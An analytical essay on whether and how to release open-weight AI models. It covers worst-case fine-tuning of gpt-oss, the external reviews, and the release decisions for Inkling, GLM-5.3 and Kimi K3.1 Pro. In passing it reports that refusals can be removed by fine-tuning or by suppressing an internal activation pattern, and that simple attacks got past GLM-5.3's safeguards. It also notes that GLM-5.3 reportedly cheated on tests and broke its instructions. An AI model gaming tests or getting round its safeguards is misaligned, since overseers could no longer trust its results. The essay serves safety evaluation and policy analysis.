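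This seems to contradict Deep Ignorance, in which filtered models knew far less about the removed subject. But halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every document on a subject. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appears in only one of them would have a 50 percent chance of disappearing. A fact that appears in ten would disappear only about once in a thousand times:

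$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

Halving the data would therefore mostly remove rare facts, and the model would still see the common ones, only less often.

The comparison is also loose, because the two models may have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. A proper experiment would train the same model twice and change only the biology data, as O'Brien and colleagues did at a much smaller scale. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filter, because it concerns the halved datasets.

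Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing half of the biology text did so little to reduce the model's performance on biology, an attacker might gain equally little by training it on more. This is plausible for ordinary biology text. But OpenAI filtered out documents because they were hazardous, and Wallace and colleagues themselves list adding them back as one way an attacker might make the model more capable.

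### Hacking: few refusals to remove

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. It trained the model on 264 of them, mostly at high-school and university level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had hacking tools and a web browser, but OpenAI blocked sites containing the solutions.

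The training barely improved the score on the professional challenges. The gain was smaller than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's, though by only 3 percentage points, according to OpenAI's model card.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0 percent. Wallace and colleagues report that some models succeeded when given a rough plan of the attack, but the model card reports no successes even with one. The scores without hints can't show which model is more dangerous, but they indicate that none of them could carry out such an attack alone.

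The fine-tuning achieved so little for two reasons. The released model had never refused any of these tasks, so removing its refusals had no effect. The browser also rarely helped, because the model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of cases and found something helpful in only 4 percent.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills of this kind, so extra hacking practice added little. But a company that turns gpt-oss into a better coding assistant would work on the same weaknesses, with no harmful intent. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless fine-tuning can produce dangerous skills as a byproduct, but the attacker they simulated was training the model for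 harm.

Besides using reinforcement learning, OpenAI trained the model to imitate a stronger internal model's successful solutions, and had the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

### Seven tries or 367

Anyone who runs the weights can also make the model attempt the same challenge repeatedly, and pays only for the computing time. Suppose every challenge gave the model a 20 percent chance of success on each try. After seven tries, it would have solved about 79 percent of them:

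$$1 - 0.8^{7} \approx 0.79$$

Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching 75 percent on the professional challenges would take 367 tries. The difference arises because real challenges vary in difficulty.

Suppose the model always solves 16 challenges out of 100, has a 5 percent chance per try on another 80, and never solves the remaining 4. The average chance of success on the first try is still 20 percent. But after seven tries the model has solved only about 40 challenges, and it needs 27 tries to get past 75. Most of the first-try successes come from the 16 challenges it always solves, and retrying those adds nothing to the total.

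Wallace and colleagues allow for this with an extra term in the formula:

$$\text{share solved after } k \text{ tries} = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on the first try, and $\alpha$ reflects how much each further try adds. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tries are independent and the formula matches the first example. If $\alpha$ is lower, retrying helps less. For instance, with a $p$ of 20 percent and an $\alpha$ of about 0.31, 367 tries would help only about as much as six independent ones.

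The estimate of 367 attempts is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. For the model card, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times, so 367 is probably far more attempts than it observed. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If the model can't solve some of them, reaching 75 percent could take many more attempts or be impossible.

The protection this gives depends on the target. An attacker searching public software for flaws can fail 366 times on a private computer without anyone noticing, but each failure on a company's live network could set off an alarm.

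### How much the tests can support

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the open rivals, which it tested without browsing in its own biology comparisons. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in an attacker's hands. The underestimate strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, because rivals that came close to gpt-oss without this help would probably have come closer with it. But it also means that the study did not measure how dangerous the models already available could become, which is worrying for absolute risk.

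The lack of further pretraining is a more serious gap. OpenAI's attacker spent its large computing budget on reinforcement learning, which is better at improving how a model uses its knowledge than at adding new facts. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful abilities depend on knowledge of the world. An attacker could use part of the same budget to train the model on papers that OpenAI had filtered out. Deep Ignorance suggests this would be slow work for anyone without a good collection of papers, but it tested much smaller models.

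Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real task. A model that can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure may not be able to guide someone through making a pathogen. The questions test important steps one at a time, while a novice would have to complete all of them in order, with real equipment.

The stand-ins could also make the model look more useful than it is. On a set of short factual questions without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 17 percent correctly and 78 percent incorrectly. A novice who can't tell the good answers from the bad would waste a lot of time on a model like this. Wallace and colleagues didn't include this tendency to answer incorrectly in their estimate of marginal risk, or how easy the model is to fine-tune, which could make it more attractive to attackers.

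OpenAI's researchers also list ways a real attacker might do better than they did. For example, their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. Tse and colleagues agree that worst-case fine-tuning is a necessary step before an open release, but they want developers to test a wider range of changes, including editing weights directly, steering the model's internal activity, merging it with other models and training a second model on its output. OpenAI's test covered only a small part of that range, though probably the part that matters most for adding new skills.

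The result therefore applies only to one fairly strong kind of attacker using mid-2025 methods, but it is still much better evidence than a refusal rate.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and the results of a trial run on o4-mini, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

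METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR's table lists eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. METR had marked six as highly urgent and considers five of those implemented.

Some of the advice changed the experiment. METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data. METR also asked for further checks of ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had made the models look more capable than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, which any test of this kind needs to do.

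ProtocolQA received so much attention because the decision depended heavily on it. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert score on all of OpenAI's four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. So o3 was below the High threshold but close to it, and a model slightly weaker than o3 wasn't necessarily far below it either. Another reviewer suggested that OpenAI stop using ProtocolQA for the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap. The new TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also trailed the experts, made the decision a little less dependent on one test.

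OpenAI only partly followed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. But it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

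The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that outsiders can't tell how high a score would have stopped the release, although they can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests. Judging the results as a whole is defensible when no single test captures the danger, but it also lets a company explain away an inconvenient result, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in releasing the model.

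OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow. It accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing and could be carried out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea or whether the thresholds were right, or to consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which anyone could use.

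METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says that its conclusions didn't change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. The reference concerned the missing threshold criteria, which METR was least satisfied with, so readers lost some information about them.

### The o3 yardstick a year later

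In August 2025, comparing gpt-oss with o3 was a reasonable way to judge it against the best hosted models, though o3 wasn't quite the most dangerous of them. In July, OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI still placed all its models well below High.

The models in the gpt-oss study couldn't complete a single simulated attack without hints. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

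The release of a stronger hosted model doesn't make gpt-oss any more capable. If o3's level of biological knowledge was tolerable in an open model in 2025, that release doesn't change this. But being below o3 is no longer a good indication of where a model stands relative to the frontier, and a developer that used the same comparison for a new model would need a better reason than that OpenAI used it.

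The test is also dated because it measured what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss with the methods and data of 2025, and the weights will stay available while both improve. An attacker in late 2026 can use newer models to write training examples or run the fine-tuning. OpenAI could measure how much this matters by repeating the test with current methods. But such an attacker would probably start from a newer and stronger open model.

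People still use gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, uses gpt-oss-120b to measure the performance of the company's own chip.

OpenAI followed gpt-oss later in 2025 with the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier that applies a deployer's written policy. It does not release open weights regularly. The nine announcements it listed between July 9 and November 4, 2026 include GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model.

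Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High threshold, and developers would then need new ways to release weights safely. They suggested methods that prevent users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. TAR was an attempt at the first of these, with limited success.

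## Inkling and GLM-5.3: deciding whether and when to open the weights

In the summer of 2026, two developers each had to decide whether a finished model's weights were safe to publish. Thinking Machines, a US company led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, tested its model Inkling and released the weights on launch day, July 15. Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected.

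### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, accepts text, images and audio, and has an Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test, beginning with the company's own. One set covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply it in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model's tools. The last paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

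Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested hacking and the weapons subjects.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew when someone was testing it.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. It reported that these versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. From all three kinds of test, the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

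OpenAI had gone further with gpt-oss by training the compliant model to excel at biology and hacking. Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, which shows what Inkling can already do but not what an attacker could teach it. This gap matters because the company promotes Inkling mainly as a base for customisation.

According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), testing found that Inkling sometimes complies with prompts about harmful subjects when they are worded indirectly or framed as role-play. Thinking Machines released the model anyway, reasoning that any open model has this weakness, and encouraged deployers to add a classifier such as Llama Guard.

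### The figures Thinking Machines left out

Thinking Machines published no scores for the tests on weapons and hacking, either for Inkling as released or for the versions fine-tuned to comply. It also didn't report how much fine-tuning it did, what data it used or which open models it used for comparison. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US companies. The fuller account of the testing is dated July 31, after the weights of both models became public.

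The card gives scores on two public safety tests, both of which measure only the model as shipped. On FORTRESS, which has adversarial prompts and harmless counterparts, Inkling scored 78.0 percent on the adversarial prompts and 95.9 percent on the harmless ones. Higher is better on both. Five other open models scored between 36.0 and 77.6 percent on the adversarial prompts, so being "in line with" open models is a loose standard. On the other test, StrongREJECT, all nine models in the comparison scored at least 98 percent, so it barely distinguishes them.

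The company's conclusion is still plausible for hacking. Z.AI had released the weights of GLM-5.2 a month earlier, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. Inkling scored 63.8 percent on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, compared with 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2, so someone looking for a hacking assistant had little reason to prefer Inkling.

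There is less evidence about biology. Inkling can also interpret pictures, so a novice might photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Thinking Machines says it considered whether features like this made harmful abilities easier to use, but it doesn't report a separate result for them.

The company held back the weights of Inkling-Small for about two weeks while it finished testing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends longer staged releases for more capable models, starting with monitored access for a few users. A later stage could be a hosted fine-tuning service, such as the company's Tinker, where customers adapt the model but the provider keeps the weights and can cut off abusers. The company released Inkling on Tinker and as a download on the same day, so the public had no intermediate stage.

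### GLM-5.3: two weeks between launch and weights

Z.AI's problem was a dangerous ability in the model rather than a gap in its refusals. The table shows results from Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, alongside those for Kimi K3 (another Chinese open-weight model) and Anthropic's Mythos 5 (which only vetted organisations can use).

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
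| CyberGym | Finding and confirming security flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Developing attacks that use known flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from training after pretraining. Z.AI wrote that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws. Z.AI hadn't intended the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

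Z.AI could have repeated the later training without the hacking exercises, which would have cost much less than a new pretraining run. Instead, it kept the ability and staged the release:

1. Vetted security partners used the model in controlled settings.
2. Z.AI widened access and offered the model through its API.
3. It published the full weights, after what it described as safety evaluations and further strengthening of the safeguards.

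In Reuters, Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the partners included Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Their work with Z.AI uncovered 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. The model found these flaws in other people's software, so they show that it could help defenders and attackers, not that its safeguards worked.

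The model card contains no results from the safety evaluation. Its hacking scores match those Z.AI announced on August 14, so either the extra work left the model's hacking ability intact or Z.AI didn't measure it again.

Baptista and Chen describe three layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training that teaches the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. Z.AI also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, a restriction it can enforce only on its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published weights.

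GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The German article puts the minimum size at 217 gigabytes, which is too large for an ordinary home computer. Even so, the model's Hugging Face page shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions by other people.

### What outsiders found after release

In September, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic stands to gain from this comparison because it competes with Z.AI and doesn't release Claude's weights. But CAISI had already found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop the model from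 helping to develop attacks, so Z.AI had a public warning about the same weakness.

Other problems emerged later. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

The delay mainly gave defenders a head start. The 2,436 flaws average about nine per project, which is a lot for volunteer maintainers to fix in two weeks, although some may have had longer because Z.AI's partners had found the flaws by launch day. Anthropic gave defenders more time by restricting its first model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months after that model was announced, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived.

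### How small additions pass a danger line

Thinking Machines judged Inkling by its marginal risk, an approach open to the objection that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and experts agree that the danger line is 60. Five developers then release models in turn, each 3 points better than the last. After $n$ releases, the score is:

$$50 + 3n$$

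The scores are therefore 53, 56, 59, 62 and 65. The fourth release passes the line, but its developer can truthfully say that it adds no more than each of the first three did. The fifth developer can justify its release even more easily, because an earlier release has already passed the line.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If every developer compares its model with the original 50 and may add at most 5 points, the second release fails because it scores 56. An absolute limit of 60 would allow three releases and stop the fourth. Under both rules, someone has to choose a number in advance and defend it, which isn't necessary when developers compare with the latest rival.

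The baseline set by existing open models has been rising quickly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A new model that matches the best open model is therefore closer to the frontier than it would have been before.

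How much GLM-5.3 appears to add also depends on which model it is compared with. On ExploitBench, it scored 22 points above Kimi K3, which looks like a large gain for open models, but 24 points below Mythos 5, so it doesn't seem to extend what AI as a whole can do. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more relevant to misuse, since criminals could download that model but couldn't get through Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos 5.

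### Replies to the objection

Holding back a model can be useful even if a rival will soon publish an equal one. In the example, if the fourth developer waits and a rival releases a model scoring 62 a month later, the delay gains only a month, but that month can be used to fix software. And if every developer decides that waiting achieves too little because a rival will release anyway, none of them will stop at the line.

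A better reply is that the benefits of open models also accumulate. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after leading US models declined to help. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines, so they don't have to depend on a few providers. Thinking Machines cites a team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws and won a US government cybersecurity competition.

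Researchers also benefit from open weights, which Thinking Machines credits with the discovery that refusals are often concentrated in the first few words of a response, and that an attacker can remove refusals by suppressing a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Developers who keep their weights private need to know this too.

These benefits could raise the danger line itself. Suppose each release adds 3 points of dangerous ability but also helps defenders enough to move the line up by 2. The score then passes the line only when:

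$$50 + 3n > 60 + 2n$$

This happens at the eleventh release instead of the fourth. The argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, since a software company can send a patch to millions of computers, while a new vaccine takes much longer to reach people. Even for hacking, the line moves only if defenders act on what they learn. Thinking Machines says the net effect of open weights on security is uncertain.

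People disagreed about how alarming GLM-5.3 was. Three days after its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that such alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a US and UK government evaluation in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, so this result is only slightly reassuring about GLM-5.3.

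### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into three zones before release:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the full weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restricts or stages access, for example through an API or for vetted researchers |
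| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds between zones should be lower for open weights. A hosted model and one about to be released openly might both score 65 on a hacking test. The company hosting the first can block suspicious requests and ban customers, so it might reasonably tolerate a 65. The same score may be too high for the second model, because its developer has to assume that no such controls will exist. The developer also has to allow for fine-tuning, which might raise the score to 72, and for every kind of attacker getting the model at once.

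Under the framework, developers are supposed to set the thresholds without a formula, by weighing four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous this year could be acceptable later if defences improve. This approach is sensible, but it gives a developer that wants to release its model a lot of room to justify doing so, much like the holistic process that METR questioned at OpenAI.

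How much testing a model needs depends partly on how it compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open releases that surpass those models, standardised evaluations for releases at about the same level, and only lighter checks for those well below it. They also advise developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases has changed what is safe to release, which addresses the problem in the five-release example.

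The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but Z.AI helped write the framework, so this assessment isn't independent. By the framework's standard, a full release should remain broadly acceptable even if someone produces an uncensored version, but Z.AI's model card includes no test of such a version. Staging can give a developer time to find out whether a model belongs in the green zone, but it doesn't qualify the model for that zone.

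### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, also covers open models that pose systemic risk. Tse and colleagues summarise the main duties as evaluating the model, testing it with adversarial attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

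Tracking incidents is the hardest of these for an open developer, because it relies on reports from users, hosting sites and researchers. Companies outside Europe also have to consider EU rules if they offer their models there. For instance, Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) names a representative and gives July 15, the day of the worldwide release, as the date Inkling entered the EU market.

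### How common worst-case tests are

Casper and colleagues wrote in their review that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models, one per organisation, as of October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. They caution that a developer may use a method without reporting it.

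Inkling makes that claim at least partly out of date. Thinking Machines has reported fine-tuning its models to comply and testing them before release, but it hasn't published the scores or reported any attempt to train them to excel at harmful tasks. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss remains much more informative. The October 2025 survey also predates Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, both from late 2026, so it can't show whether their developers ran such a test.

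## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data before release

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 model, before publishing the weights. Z.AI had decided against doing this with GLM-5.3. Three months before K3.1 Pro, the British and American governments had tested its predecessor, Kimi K3, and published their findings while K3's weights were still private.

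### The government tests of K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report on two tests, one of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and one of attacking a network.

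The exploit test was ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark that Z.AI also used for GLM-5.3. It has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns more credit the further it gets through a series of steps: reaching the faulty code, making it crash, reading and writing memory at will, hijacking the program, and running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32 percent and never reached the last step. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models.

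The network test simulates a company with about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier than most real targets because it has no defenders, doesn't penalise the attacker for setting off alarms and contains a route that its designers left open on purpose.

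This is fairly thin evidence for an overall ranking. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and they estimated its general hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. But the security company Irregular reached a similar view of K3's progress. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

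The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. They had switched off the US companies' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. The public versions had these safeguards on, so the scores overstate how far K3 trailed the US models in practical usefulness to a criminal.

Moonshot published the weights on schedule, though *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

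### Where the hacking skill came from

K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its improvement over K3 to reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks at once. As Moonshot scaled up this later training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced that skill to two stages of training.

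One was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and the final tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but from a smaller selection of text with more of what the developer wants it to be good at, such as code, mathematics and long technical documents. Moonshot found security material mixed into this general data. It may have got through because a filter that selects for quality would keep a careful write-up of how someone broke into a web server, which is also good technical writing.

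The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model works on a task in a sealed-off computer, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the successful attempts. The model might have to repair a program until it passes its tests in an ordinary coding task, or break into a program in a security task. Hacking suits this kind of training very well because a program can check whether the break-in worked.

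Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This seems right about the stray documents but a bit generous about the security tasks, since somebody had to add those to the training data, even if they meant them for defence.

Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. The company didn't have to repeat K3's pretraining, so it avoided much of the expense of fixing a late finding by changing the training data. However, leaving the material out of the later stages could only stop K3.1 Pro from learning more hacking, not remove what K3 had already learned.

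### About a sixth of the rise

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit writing. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. To pass, it must run code of its choice on the target within three attempts.

Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained with the hacking data left in. Few developers have made such a comparison public. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the company's scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The last column is inferred from the percentages.

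| Model | Tasks solved | If the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal took back 9.5 of them:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

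So about five-sixths of the increase survived.

Even the sixth is uncertain, because the test may have been very small. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, though they would also fit 42 or 63. If there were 21 tasks, the entire measured effect is two tasks. If two equally skilled versions of a model differed on only two tasks, the unfiltered one would solve both a quarter of the time by chance.

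There is also a reason to think the test understates the effect. With three attempts per task, a model can get noticeably worse and still pass most of the time. If every task were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt, $p$, would follow from the share of tasks solved, $s$:

$$p = 1 - (1-s)^{1/3}$$

This gives about 13 percent for K3, 43 percent for the released K3.1 Pro and 54 percent for K3.1 Pro without the removal. By this measure, the removal reversed a bit more than a quarter of the rise rather than a sixth, so the fraction depends partly on how many tries the model gets. These numbers are only a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty.

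K3.1 Pro's score of 81 percent also doesn't mean it could break into 81 percent of any other set of targets. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require running code on the target, but it didn't manage to run code on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Moonshot's tasks must be much easier, or the hint must help a lot. Moonshot's test is useful for comparing two versions of one model, but not much use for judging how dangerous either is.

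### Filtering a skill

In the Deep Ignorance experiments, filtering the training data left models scoring close to chance on questions about the targeted biology. Moonshot's filtering had a much smaller effect. One likely reason is that writing an exploit is mostly ordinary programming.

Suppose a program crashes when it opens a damaged photo. A programmer who wants to fix it reads the code, works out that the size recorded in the file can be larger than the file itself, finds where the program relies on that size without checking it, and builds a test file that reproduces the crash. An attacker does all of this too. The programmer then adds a check, while the attacker works out how to use the crash to take control of the machine. Even if the model's developer removes every example of that last step from the training data, the model will still have nearly all the skills it needs to work it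 out.

Long attacks also require persistence and skill with tools, which gpt-oss lacked when OpenAI tried to train it to hack and which Moonshot's extra training improved most. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general test of working at a computer's command line, rose from 13 percent for K3 to 67 percent for K3.1 Pro. A ranking built from more than 17,500 real user sessions showed a similar change. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), K3 had been worse than the average model at running commands without errors, and K3.1 Pro was the best of the open models. A model that improved this much at debugging other people's software very likely got better at attacking it too.

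But K3 itself is evidence that the two skills are partly separable. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 scored close to leading US models on popular benchmarks, yet it got less than half their score on ExploitBench. Something beyond everyday coding ability separates K3 from those models, perhaps familiarity with the tricks that defeat modern protections, or just persistence on very hard problems. If it is mostly familiarity, removing hacking data more thoroughly might achieve more than Moonshot's removal did.

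Moonshot's comparison can't settle this, because filtering could have a small effect for at least two reasons. The skill may come from general coding, or the filter may have missed a lot of security material that the model then learned from. The second explanation is plausible, because Anthropic's first attempt at filtering weapons data failed even though it looked successful on the filter's own test. Researchers could distinguish the two by training several versions with progressively stricter filters and checking whether the exploit score keeps falling. If it levels off well above K3's score, general coding probably accounts for the remaining skill.

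Moonshot could also have reduced the model's hacking skill further by cutting general coding tasks that resemble security work, but that would have made K3.1 Pro worse at coding, which is what most customers want from it. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so any loss in ordinary coding ability from removing the hacking data was evidently tolerable.

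### The three-month rule

Moonshot said it removed the hacking data because it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Despite the word "absolute", this is a judgement of marginal risk, with closed models as the baseline. That baseline is lenient, since closed models come with filters and bans that K3.1 Pro's weights lack. A comparison with other open models would be stricter. On Moonshot's test, removing the hacking data moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it. Artificial Analysis ranks K3.1 Pro higher, with 64 percent on its Cyber Index to the DeepSeek model's 57 percent. The index tests how well models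 find and fix flaws (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

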